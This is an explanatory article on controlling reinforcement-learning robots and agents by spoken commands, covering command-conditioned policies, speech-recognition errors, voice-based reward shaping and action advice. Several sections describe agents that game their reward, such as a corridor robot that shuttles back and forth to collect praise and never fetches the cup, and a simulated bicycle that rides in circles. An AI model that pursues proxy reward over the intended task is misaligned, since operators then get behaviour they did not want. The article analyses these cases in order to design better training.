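# Steering reinforcement-learning agents by voice, and checking that they do what the operator meant

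## How a spoken command reaches a learning agent

Steering a learning agent by voice means using spoken commands to direct a machine that learned its behaviour through training. The machine may be a robot arm, a simulated car, a video game character or a program that operates other software. The person who speaks is the operator. Voice appeals most when the operator's hands and eyes are busy. For example, a surgeon at the console of a surgical robot has to turn to another monitor to look at a scan. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that brings up scans and patient records on a spoken request.

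The operator has an intent, the outcome they want, and puts it into a spoken command, which may express it badly or incompletely. The agent has a policy, a function that picks its next action from what it observes. Voice control works when the information that reaches the policy preserves the operator's intent, and when training has made the policy respond to that information.

### A robot in a corridor

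Suppose, for example, that a small robot starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor, with a cup in the leftmost cell and a bowl in the rightmost. The state is the robot's position. The actions are "left" and "right", and each moves the robot one cell. A run ends when the robot reaches either object. After every action the robot receives a numerical reward, which is 1 for reaching the cup and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

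Reward that comes sooner usually counts for more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time t as the sum of the rewards from then on, each shrunk by a further power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the cup gets 0 for its first move and 1 for its second, a return of 0.9. A robot that steps right first and then walks back needs four moves, and its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Training therefore favours the direct route, even without an explicit rule about routes. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the first move from the middle cell would have a return of 0 in either direction.

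The usual notation for a policy is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Now suppose the operator names the object to fetch, the cup half the time and the bowl half the time, and the reward goes with the object named. A policy that takes in only the robot's position cannot tell the two kinds of run apart. If it always goes left it earns 0.9 on half its runs and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.45. The remedy is to add the command c as a second input:

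π(a | s, c)

This is a command-conditioned policy. In the middle cell, π(left | s, "cup") should be close to 1 and π(left | s, "bowl") close to 0, which raises the average return to 0.9. Murphy gives the same construction with a goal g in place of the command. The policy that always goes left also succeeds on every cup run, so testing it with the word "cup" alone would not reveal that it ignores the command.

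The basic way to train one policy for many goals, as described in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), is to draw a goal and a starting state at random, let the agent run, and penalize it at every step until it meets the goal. The same paper warns that this works poorly in practice because such a sparse reward carries little information. Trial and error also takes millions or billions of interactions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019). Most of the language experiments reviewed in that survey used sentences that a program had generated from a simple grammar. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, improves the policy from its own recent runs while limiting how far a single update can change it.

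The command c can be speech, a typed word, a category number or a vector that software computes from a recording. The policy learns what "cup" means only from the reward. If the programmer had swapped the two rewards by mistake, the robot would learn to fetch the bowl on hearing "cup", and its return would still be high.

### Robots that learn by copying

Many robots follow spoken requests without reinforcement learning. Imitation learning, for example, uses no reward and instead fits the policy to recordings of someone doing the task. For the corridor, a person would drive the robot to the cup a hundred times and to the bowl a hundred times, label each run with the matching command, and train the policy to predict the driver's next move from the robot's position and the label.

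*RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, presents both an imitation objective and a reinforcement-learning objective for the same instruction-conditioned policy π. Imitation maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recorded data, where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted reward on the agent's own runs. Imitation doesn't require an engineer to write a reward function. Its best-known weakness is that careful demonstrators seldom go off course, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover when the robot does.

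Most large robot policies of recent years begin as a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Further training then teaches the network to output robot movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model, as *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines the term. The model takes camera images, a language instruction and, for manipulation, the robot's own joint readings, and it usually outputs a short sequence of future actions. Most recent models have three to seven billion parameters. One of them, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data that people produced by remote control.

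The default way to adapt such a model to a particular robot is again to fit it to demonstrations. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, if at all. Kadam and Parsa single out a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and interventions by experts. Engineers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. On the hardest of those tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. But a builder can skip reinforcement learning and still get a robot that does as the operator asks, by putting a speech recogniser in front of a model that has only copied demonstrations.

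### Where a person can influence training

A person can influence the robot in the corridor in four ways. They can say "good robot" when it reaches the cup, and software turns the praise into reward. They can say "go left", which names the action to take; researchers call this action advice. They can say "cup", which sets the goal input c. Or they can drive the robot to the cup, and the recording is added to the training data.

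Most schemes in the literature are variations on these. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) separates work in which the human acts as a second policy, suggesting or overriding actions, from work in which the human acts as the reward function. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes types of feedback by scope. A demonstration typically covers a whole episode and a correction only a few steps, while descriptive feedback identifies a feature, such as an undesirable joint position.

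All of this takes human time. *CueLearner* (2025) calls direct use of a teacher's input inefficient and describes a common alternative, which is to train an auxiliary policy on the teacher's demonstrations, advice or scores and use it in place of the teacher in new situations. The policy predicts what the teacher would have said, and its predictions can be wrong.

Praise, advice and recordings can all change the policy itself, but once training is over, a goal input such as the word "cup" changes only what the robot does on that run. The robot responds to the word because the command varied during training and the correct behavior depended on it.

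### From intent to outcome

Carrying out a spoken command takes at least five conversions: intent into words, words into a transcript or some other encoding of the audio, the encoding into an internal command, the command into actions, and actions into an outcome. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward, 2020), the report of a workshop of speech and robotics researchers, describes much the same path in more detail. It stresses that uncertainty enters at every component, so a robot can never count on a fully correct reading of what the user wants.

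A spoken command can be incomplete even before a machine processes it. If a person points at a box, then at a shelf, and says "put that there", a bystander understands, but the words alone identify neither the object nor the place.

The speech recogniser may get the words wrong. The surgical assistant built by Park and colleagues transcribed "CT" as "city", "lung" as "long" and "zoom" as "June". That assistant is a cascade, which transcribes speech first and then passes the text on. Systems that take speech directly skip the transcript, but they can still encode the sound badly.

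A correct transcript can still produce the wrong internal command. "Could you reduce coronal image?" was a request to zoom out, but the surgical assistant moved to a different slice of the scan. In *NarrativeFlow* (2026), which predicts a robot's motion from a picture and a sentence, the instruction to place a spatula just behind an eggplant produced a motion that grasped the eggplant. Observers usually discover such mistakes only by watching the robot. *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy whose internal commands people can read, because the first stage of the network turns the instruction into a sequence of discrete motion codes. When testers reworded familiar instructions, the codes in 181 episodes belonged to some other task, and all of those episodes failed. In 175 of them, the robot carried out the wrongly selected task, so the movement stage had followed its codes correctly. The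 error came from the first stage and was visible in the codes before the robot moved.

A robot can plan the right steps and still fail to carry them out. *Instruct2Act* (2026) reports that a robot arm succeeded in 90% of 80 trials on jobs such as pouring and table cleaning. Of the eight failures, two came from a wrong sequence of steps, three from execution errors, a category that includes poor object detection and slipping grasps, and three from general faults such as the robot hanging.

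The last conversion, from actions to outcome, is easy to overlook. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of people's reactions to robot mistakes, describes a coffee-making robot that dropped the capsule on the floor, still made the movements to load it, closed the machine and brewed plain water.

### What the losses add up to

Suppose a system hears 95% of commands correctly, interprets 90% of those correctly, and carries out 80% of those. Of 1,000 commands, 950 get past the recogniser, 855 reach the policy in the right form and 684 end in the right action:

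0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives an overall rate of 68.4%. The 95% for hearing is plausible. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people each spoke 30 commands to a robot arm, and recognition averaged 97.9%, with mistakes only in the longer, multi-step instructions. Perfect recognition would raise the overall rate only to 72%, whereas perfect execution would raise it to 85.5%, so work on execution could help more.

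The calculation assumes that each percentage covers only the commands that passed the previous stage. Separately measured accuracies multiply correctly only if failures at different stages are independent, and a long, mumbled sentence is probably harder at every stage. The calculation also assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake, that no mistake produces the right result by luck, and that each command gets one attempt. It starts from the operator's words, so it doesn't measure whether they were well chosen.

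The surgical assistant breaks two of these assumptions, and Park and colleagues measured the effect on 240 commands. The assistant's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. It is 65.8% if every stage must be right, 89.2% if commands count when a downstream language model repaired the transcript (changing "city" back to "CT", for example), and 95.8% if users can also restate commands the assistant rejects.

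The calculation can also include corrections by the operator. If the operator notices every failure, can undo it, and gets one more try with the same odds, success rises from 68.4% to 1 − 0.316², or 90%. If the operator catches only half the failures, it rises to about 79%. A second try helps less when the cause persists, as with an accent that the recogniser handles badly, and it doesn't help at all when the failure can't be undone, as when the agent has dropped the glass.

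Marge and colleagues distinguish a non-understanding, where the robot arrives at no clear interpretation, from a misunderstanding, where it arrives at a wrong one. The robot can respond to a non-understanding by asking the person to repeat, but a misunderstanding gives it no such cue, so the operator has to catch it. The surgical assistant's retries address non-understandings, since they start when the software classes a command as invalid. When its builders tried 15 requests that it could not fulfill, it accepted three as valid. People do seem to notice visible mistakes. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, people reacted to 97.67% of the robot's errors, and for 58.14% of the errors they volunteered information about what had gone wrong.

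The system still has to treat the speaker's reaction as a correction. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, point out that a conventional recogniser treats a follow-up remark as new input. If it transcribes "Megan" as "Morgan" and the speaker objects, it treats the objection as another sentence of dictation. Their system first classifies each remark as confirmation, new input or correction, and only then edits the text.

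### Hearing, obeying and doing what the operator wanted

Hearing a command correctly, obeying it, and doing what the operator wanted are three different things, though people often treat success at one as success at all three. In the examples above, the eggplant robot had a correct instruction and did not follow it, while the coffee robot worked through the steps of the request and served hot water. An agent can also mishear a command and still understand it, as the surgical assistant did when it transcribed "age info" as "Age in full" but worked out that the surgeon wanted the patient's age.

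Hearing has a standard measure. Word error rate compares the transcript with the words the person spoke, counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing ones (deletions, D) and the added ones (insertions, I), and divides by the number of words spoken, N:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate weighs every error the same, as *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) observes. This is a serious defect for someone giving commands. Suppose an operator says "Okay so um could you please just go ahead and turn the heater to 22", which is fifteen words. If the recogniser loses the first ten, its word error rate is 67%, but the heater still goes to 22. If it gets only the last word wrong and writes 32, the rate is 7%, but the heater goes to the wrong temperature. In a similar pair of examples from Jiang and colleagues, dropping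 "um", "maybe" and "just" from a seven-word request to open a window gives an error rate of 42.9% without changing what is requested, while garbling the name of the software in a six-word request gives a rate of 16.7% and ruins the request.

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how much it matters which word in a transcript is wrong. They made one edit at a time to the transcripts of 210 requests to a software agent, keeping the number and type of edits equal so that only the role of the damaged word differed. They then measured the share of requests for which the agent produced the right tool call, such as one that sets a thermostat.

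| Damaged word | Loss of correct actions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Other non-critical word | 1.4 |
| Function word ("the" to "a") | 2.9 |
| Other value the tool needs | 9.5 |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 |
| Name of a person, place or thing | 17.1 |
| Number | 21.9 |
| Negation | 25.7 |

The study used synthetic English speech, and each request called for at most one tool call, so the exact figures may not carry over to a robot in a noisy kitchen. The ordering is plausible in any setting, and some testers already act on it. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), for example, reports a separate error rate for sums of money because errors in those words cost money. It also treats a number in digits and the same number in words as equal, which Wang and colleagues do not, so word error rates are not directly comparable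 between studies.

The same experiments distinguish errors in speech recognition from errors in choosing an action. Across 594 requests, Wang and colleagues' agent chose the right action 82.3% of the time when given a perfect transcript. With three real recognisers, whose word error rates ranged from 6.3% to 8.1%, its accuracy fell to between 71.9% and 74.9%. Recognition errors therefore lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the agent chose wrongly on nearly 18% of requests even with a perfect transcript. It ran on a seven-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer of these errors.

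It is harder to score whether the operator got what they wanted, because testers can't tell from a recording what the operator meant. They instead use a reference action or a check that a simulator runs at the end of an episode. The usual success rate is the share of runs that pass such a check. If an operator asks for "the cup", meaning the clean one, and the robot brings the dirty one, it has heard every word and obeyed the sentence, and it passes a check that only tests whether a cup arrived.

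## A robot trained by spoken praise and criticism

In *Dynamic Reward Shaping: Training a Robot by Voice* (2010), Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda turned a person's spoken praise and criticism into reward for a simulated robot learning navigation tasks. Reward shaping means adding extra reward during training to guide an agent. Usually an engineer fixes this extra reward in advance, but here it depended on what the person watching the robot said and when they said it, and some of it could be wrong.

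### Turning words into numbers

The system gave certain words a fixed value. According to Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, it had a vocabulary of 250 words, in which "excellent" was worth +50 and "terrible" −50. The same group kept these values in a later system, which León, Tenorio and Morales (2013), in *Human Interaction for Effective Reinforcement Learning*, describe in more detail. There "good" was worth +10, "bad" −10, and announcing that the robot had reached the goal +100. Short phrases such as "not like that" had values too. A speech recogniser called Sphinx 3 produced the words, and the software added their value to the reward from the task itself:

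R = R_task + R_user

In the later system, R_task was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for leaving the robot's working area and −1 for any other step. When the operator said nothing, R_user was zero and the robot learned in the ordinary way.

The 2010 robot learned with an algorithm called SARSA. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the rule that corrects the estimate after every move:

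Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the new state, a′ the action the agent takes next, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the robot is back in the five-cell corridor, with the cup at the left end as its goal, all its estimates at 0 and α at 0.5. It steps left from the middle cell and receives −1. If the operator is silent, the estimate for that step falls to −0.5. If the operator says "excellent", the reward becomes 49 and the estimate rises to 24.5. Stepping left now has the highest estimate in that cell, although the robot has never found the cup. Without the remark, the robot would first have to reach the cup by chance, and the effect of reaching it would then spread back through the estimates one cell at a time.

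Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues reported that the robot learned faster with voice, even when the feedback was noisy. León and colleagues later measured how much time voice saved on a real robot arm, which had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. The arm learned with Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA. They repeated the experiments 12 times and averaged the results.

| What the arm learned from | Total training time |
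|---|---|
| Trial and error only | about 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Trial and error after human demonstrations | about 3 hours 10 minutes |
| The same, with a few seconds of simulated practice between runs | about 2 hours |
| The same, with spoken feedback | about 1 hour |

Adding voice therefore halved the time needed with the other two aids alone. The speaker had never worked with robots or learning systems, and the recogniser misrecognised roughly 20% of what they said. In a final check on 100 random pairs of start and end positions, the arm completed the task 88 times. In another 7 trials it reached both positions but failed to grasp the object or dropped it, and in the other 5 it missed at least one position.

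The hour saved cannot be attributed to praise and criticism alone, because the experiment did not test them separately from commands. About 60% of the operator's interventions were commands such as "left" or "up", and the other 40% judged what the arm had done. The software turned both kinds into reward.

### How praise can teach a robot to go in circles

Extra reward changes the return the robot is trained to maximise, so it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the corridor robot receives the arm's task rewards, 100 for reaching the cup and −1 for any other move, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Going straight to the cup from the middle cell takes two moves and has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89.

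Now the operator says "excellent" every time the robot steps from the middle cell to the cell beside the cup. Going straight there earns 49 + 0.9 × 100 = 139. But the robot could also step back to the middle and collect the praise again. Each round trip earns 49 on the way out and −1 on the way back, which is worth 49 − 0.9 = 48.1 at the start of the trip. Each later trip counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before it, so shuttling forever has a return of

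48.1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 253

The best policy under the combined reward is never to pick up the cup. Every "excellent" was for a step in the right direction.

Milder praise is safer, but how mild it has to be depends on the discount factor γ, which the operator never sees. If the operator says "good" instead of "excellent", going straight earns a reward of 99 and shuttling earns about 43, so the robot fetches the cup. If γ is raised to 0.99, later rewards count for more. Going straight then earns 108 and shuttling earns about 403, so the robot shuttles instead.

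In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm used a form of SARSA to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

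### Added reward that leaves the best policy alone

There is a form of extra reward that can't cause this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential on each move:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, suitable potentials are 55.6 for the cell beside the cup and 0 for every other cell. Entering the cell beside the cup then earns 0.9 × 55.6 = 50, the same as "excellent". Stepping back out brings a penalty of 55.6, which discounting by one step reduces to 50, so the round trip earns no extra reward. Picking up the cup also means leaving the cell and brings the same penalty, so the return for going straight to the cup is again 89, as it was without the added rewards.

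The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a whole run, each state's potential comes in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign at the same discount, and only the potential of the starting state survives:

F₀ + γ·F₁ + γ²·F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

This assumes the potential is zero where the run ends. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen derives the matching result for single actions. Under the shaped reward, the best achievable value of action a in state s is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so the best action remains the best.

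Although the bonus always cancels, it helps because the robot receives it early, when it knows little. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives this bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it. A good potential approximates the true value of each state, for example by decreasing with distance from the goal.

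Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the task, this is the only form of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Spoken praise does not have this form. To match the formula, an operator who says "excellent" when the robot enters a cell would have to cancel that praise with slightly stronger criticism when the robot leaves, even if it leaves to do the right thing, and nobody talks to a robot that way. Software could instead store the praise as a potential for the place where the robot earned it and calculate the added reward from the stored values. The guarantee would hold once those values stopped changing.

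### What the claim of convergence needs

Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues knew that their feedback would be irregular and sometimes mistaken. They argued that learning still converges as long as most of the feedback in each state is consistent with the goal. This is plausible when mistakes are scattered, but a consistent majority is not enough to ensure convergence.

Convergence means only that the estimates approach fixed values. If the operator's remarks about each action average out to a stable number, SARSA can converge to the best policy for the task reward plus that average, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rate. That policy still might not fetch the cup.

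The value of each remark matters as well as the number of remarks. If an operator says "good" (+10) four times about a correct move and "terrible" (−50) once, 80% of the feedback is consistent with the goal, but the average is (4 × 10 − 50) / 5 = −2, which mildly punishes the correct move. This can happen even with a careful operator, because a misheard word can also be given the wrong value.

Perfectly consistent feedback doesn't rule out loops either. In the corridor, all of the operator's feedback agreed with the goal. The argument also needs a condition on whole routes, such as that no route back to the same state earns enough praise to beat finishing the task. Criticism can help meet this condition. If the operator also says "terrible" whenever the robot steps back, the return from shuttling falls from 253 to about 16, well below the return from going straight to the cup. But people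 may not criticise enough. In the experiment by Knierim and colleagues described below, teachers who could say only "yes" and "no" said "yes" significantly more often overall.

The operator can also correct the robot by permanently stopping the praise. If the robot keeps exploring and learning, its estimates then drift back to those it would have learned from the task alone. León and colleagues expect users to give a lot of feedback at first and only occasional suggestions later, which would help.

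In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether human teachers would notice the loop and stop rewarding it. The teachers trained cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden, giving on-screen feedback that ranged from an electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. Of the 39 people who judged single moves, 36 created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog could exploit. Many praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

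In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that learned during the training. Some of the dogs ran reinforcement-learning algorithms that treated the feedback as reward. These dogs learned to stay on the path but did not reliably complete the task, because they kept collecting praise along the way and their teachers did not cut it back. Other dogs treated each reaction as evidence about what the teacher wanted and worked out which behaviour would best explain the feedback so far. These dogs learned the whole task.

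The comparison with the 2010 robot is imperfect. The dogs' only reward came from the teacher, whereas the robot also received a task reward for reaching its goal, which can outweigh modest praise. And when Ho and colleagues had people train a dog that was programmed to improve, the teachers did lower the rewards for intermediate steps over time. Those rewards were still positive after seven days of perfect behaviour, although by then the one six-step loop in the test no longer produced a net positive reward on average. Even so, people seem to use praise mainly to indicate that an action was correct, while a reinforcement learner tries to accumulate as much of it as possible.

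### Scoring any remark

A fixed list also fails when the operator uses a phrase that isn't on it. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot* (Jeon, Kim and Kang, 2021) replaced the list with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is. The robot had to keep a small table level while lifting it together with a person. A commercial speech recogniser transcribed the person's remark, and a second program scored the transcript between −1 and 1. "Well done" scored 0.8 and "Try again" scored −0.5. The robot's total reward was this score plus a task reward of 0.5 for a level table and −0.3 or −0.5 for mistakes, so a single remark could outweigh the task reward.

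The person gave only 100 remarks in 20,000 training episodes, and the timing of those remarks mattered. Jeon and colleagues trained the system 30 times under each condition and counted how often it ended up with the best policy. With Adam, a common training method, it did so in 73% of runs without voice and in 96% when all the remarks came at the start. When the person instead gave ten remarks every 2,000 episodes, it did so in 60% of runs, fewer than without voice. With plain gradient descent, the figures were 80%, 86% and 80%, in the same order.

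These samples are small, and the gap between 80% and 86% is only two runs. Still, the advantage of early feedback fits the argument about silence. Early remarks can point the learner in the right direction, and the task reward alone then corrects any distortion over thousands of episodes. Late remarks disturb estimates that have already begun to settle, and Jeon and colleagues saw spikes in the training error when feedback came periodically.

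### What the transcript drops

Both the word list and the sentiment score rely on a transcript, so a grudging "good" and a delighted one earn the same reward. León and colleagues recognised this problem, remarking that shouting "stop!" at a robot heading for a staircase is not the same as gently telling it to stop before a new command.

The missing information is prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and intonation of speech. Knierim and colleagues describe an early experiment, from 2007, in which Kim and Scassellati used prosody directly as feedback. Their system measured three acoustic features in 25-millisecond snippets of a person's speech and used them to refine a robot's waving through Q-learning.

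Knierim and colleagues wanted to know what teachers' voices reveal about the task. To study how people use tone with an agent that responds to it, they needed such an agent, but they couldn't build one without already knowing how people use tone. They therefore had a person secretly control the robot. In each of 14 pairs, one participant, the teacher, saw a grid with a nut, a squirrel and three bombs, and had to guide the robot to the nut and then to the squirrel. The other participant saw only an empty grid, heard the teacher's voice, and steered the robot with arrow keys. The teacher, who believed a computer was listening, could say only "yes" and "no" and had instructions to speak as if to a two-year-old.

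Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly louder than "yes", and seven used a different pitch for the two words. These differences add little for a learning agent, because a transcript already separates "yes" from "no". Tone would be more useful if it separated a mild "no" from an urgent one.

To look for this, the researchers compared tone with the advantage of each move:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

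V(s) is the value of the state if the agent acts optimally from there, so the advantage is zero for the best move and more negative for worse moves. Loudness correlated significantly with advantage for only three of the 14 teachers. Those correlations were weak, no larger than about 0.25, and one of that size was in the wrong direction. Pitch correlated significantly with advantage for only one teacher. Across all teachers together, neither feature correlated significantly with advantage.

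Even these weak correlations probably overstate how informative tone is. Before computing them, the researchers gave the features of every "no" a minus sign. A teacher who says "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones, always at the same volume, would therefore still produce a positive correlation between "loudness" and advantage. The measure combines word and tone, so it can't show how much tone contributes.

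The team also used the recordings to train an agent with TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the teacher's feedback and picks the move with the best prediction. TAMER ignores future feedback, in effect setting γ to 0, so the agent doesn't learn to step back to earn praise again later. For three of the four teachers whose recordings had no gaps, the version that used tone as well as words chose the best move significantly more often, but the difference was not significant over all four. The agent learned from finished recordings, so the teachers could not react to what it had learned.

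### Tone in three video games

A second study by Knierim and colleagues used remarks made during a demonstration instead of praise given during trial and error. One person played three Atari games for ten minutes each, saying "yes" or "no" while playing. An existing method, T-REX, ranks stretches of play, learns a reward function that agrees with the ranking, and then trains an agent on that reward by reinforcement learning. The researchers added a term that pushed the reward function to score two stretches alike when the player had said the same word over both at a similar pitch.

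The researchers chose pitch based on the recordings, in which a higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with larger gains in the game and a higher-pitched "no" with losses or smaller gains. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 for "yes" and from −0.12 to −0.77 for "no", and those for Ms. Pac-Man were not significant.

| Game | Average score without voice | Average score with voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.0 | 663.3 |
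| Seaquest | 679.3 | 704.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,235.2 | 1,781.3 |

The gains of about 60%, 4% and 44% come from a single player, and each score is the best of three training runs, which makes chance differences look larger. The version with voice received both the words and the pitch, and no version received the words alone, so the improvement could come entirely from knowing when the player said "yes" and "no".

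Later work on tone as a training signal is hard to find, and it is still an open question whether tone helps an agent that already receives the words. An experiment to settle this would train one group of agents on the transcript and another on the transcript plus tone, with many teachers who can hear and see the agent respond. It would also have to account for the delay in feedback, since a remark often refers to something the agent did a second or two earlier.

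## Spoken advice that replaces the agent's next action

Action advice tells the robot its next move, while praise comes after a move and leaves the robot to find better ones by trial. Najar and Chetouani call advice "guidance" and praise "feedback". León and colleagues' software turned spoken directions such as "left" into reward, but making the agent carry out the advised action is more direct. The designer then has to decide how long the agent must follow the advice, which determines how much harm a mistaken or misheard word can cause.

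### Advice for a single move

Cruz, Twiefel and colleagues (2015), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning through Speech Guidance in a Domestic Scenario*, trained a simulated robot to clean a table with occasional spoken advice. Cruz (2017) describes the experiment in detail in *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. The robot learned with SARSA, and on about one step in five it could receive advice such as "get the sponge". The adviser was a program that knew the task and played recordings of a human voice. A speech recogniser matched the sounds in each recording to the closest of 33 permitted sentences. These sentences covered seven kinds of advice, because some, such as "grasp the sponge" and "lift the sponge", counted as the same instruction.

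If a second program predicted that the advised action was possible, the robot carried it out instead of its own choice, then went back to selecting its own actions. The robot did not store the advice, so the advice affected later behavior only through the ordinary SARSA updates.

The team tried five microphones. At a distance of one metre, the best led to errors in 3% of sentences and the worst in 30%. Cruz estimates the share of steps on which the robot received correct advice as

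0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − sentence error rate)

where 0.2 is the chance of receiving advice and 0.9 the chance that the adviser is right. This comes to 17.5% for the best microphone and 12.6% for the worst. Over 100 training runs with each, the robot needed fewer actions than a robot without advice, and there was no significant difference between the two microphones.

This robustness is surprising, because elsewhere in the thesis small amounts of bad advice did a lot of harm. In those experiments, one software agent advised another on a quarter of its steps. The learner did about as well as with perfect advice when 95% of the advice was right, but only about as well as with no adviser when 80% was right. Errors probably did less harm in the speech experiment because a misheard sentence could still belong to the right kind of advice, and the feasibility check removed impossible actions. Also, in the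 algorithm as Cruz prints it, the 0.9 is an additional probability of receiving advice, so the adviser stayed silent when it was supposed to give wrong advice.

### Advice that the agent keeps

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) makes advice last for a while. The name comes from a comparison with physics, in which advice pushes the agent in one direction until "friction" ends the push.

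1. A speech recogniser transcribes anything the operator has said. If it is advice, the agent stores it for the current state, overwriting any older advice there, and begins to follow it.
2. While the advice lasts, the agent takes the advised action at every step. It also stores the advice for each state it passes through, but only if that state has none yet.
3. After a set number of steps the push ends. From then on, the agent checks whether it has stored advice for the state it is in and, if so, follows it.
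4. If there is no stored advice, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Bayesian Q-learning chooses the action.
5. The agent carries out the action and uses the reward to update its value estimates, whoever chose the action.

The operator therefore needs to advise only once in each state. The advice stays stored until the operator speaks new advice in that same state.

The number of steps for which new advice persists is

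S = Δt × U

where Δt is the desired time between pieces of advice in seconds and U is the number of steps the agent takes per second. With 4 seconds and 5 steps per second, the agent follows each word for 20 steps. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with 2 to 8 seconds and never going below half a second, because a person might not notice that the agent had responded.

The number of steps for which the agent follows advice also has to suit the environment. In the test game, the shortest solution takes only 10 steps, so an agent that followed "down" for 20 would overshoot its turn unless the operator interrupted. The simulations used 5 steps. The published pseudocode also doesn't restart the count when new advice interrupts old, so if "left" interrupts "up" after 15 of 20 steps, "left" lasts only 5.

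### Praise as evidence about the right action

Krening and Feigh compared their method with Policy Shaping, which learns from "good" and "bad" but doesn't turn them into reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each remark as evidence about which action is right. Their formula uses the consistency C, the probability that a remark is correct, and Δ(a), the number of times the teacher has approved action a in this state minus the number of times they have disapproved of it. If exactly one action is best, the probability that it is a is proportional to

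C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

Suppose C is 0.8 and the operator has said "good" once, after the corridor robot stepped left from the middle cell. Given that feedback, left is the best action with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2.

The agent also has evidence from its own rewards. Bayesian Q-learning keeps a probability distribution for the value of each action instead of a single estimate. To estimate the probability that each action is best, the agent repeatedly draws a random value from each distribution and counts how often each action comes out highest. Suppose this gives 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right. Policy Shaping multiplies these by the probabilities from the advice, which gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for left and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for right. After rescaling these to add up to 1, the robot goes left with probability 0.63. A second "good" raises this to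 0.87.

Since the praise never enters the reward, the robot gains nothing by going in circles to collect it. Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a road-crossing game. When the teacher commented correctly on every move, Policy Shaping learned faster in both games than three methods that first converted the comments into numbers. Policy Shaping was the best in Frogger but not in Pac-Man when the teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time.

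However, reward can outweigh the teacher's feedback. If further experience makes the robot 99.9% sure that right is best, it has only a 6% chance of going left, even after three consistent "goods" for left.

### Why advice might have to bind

Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the teaching, which could be to shorten training or to have the agent do the task the way the person wants. Krening and Feigh base their case for stored advice on this question.

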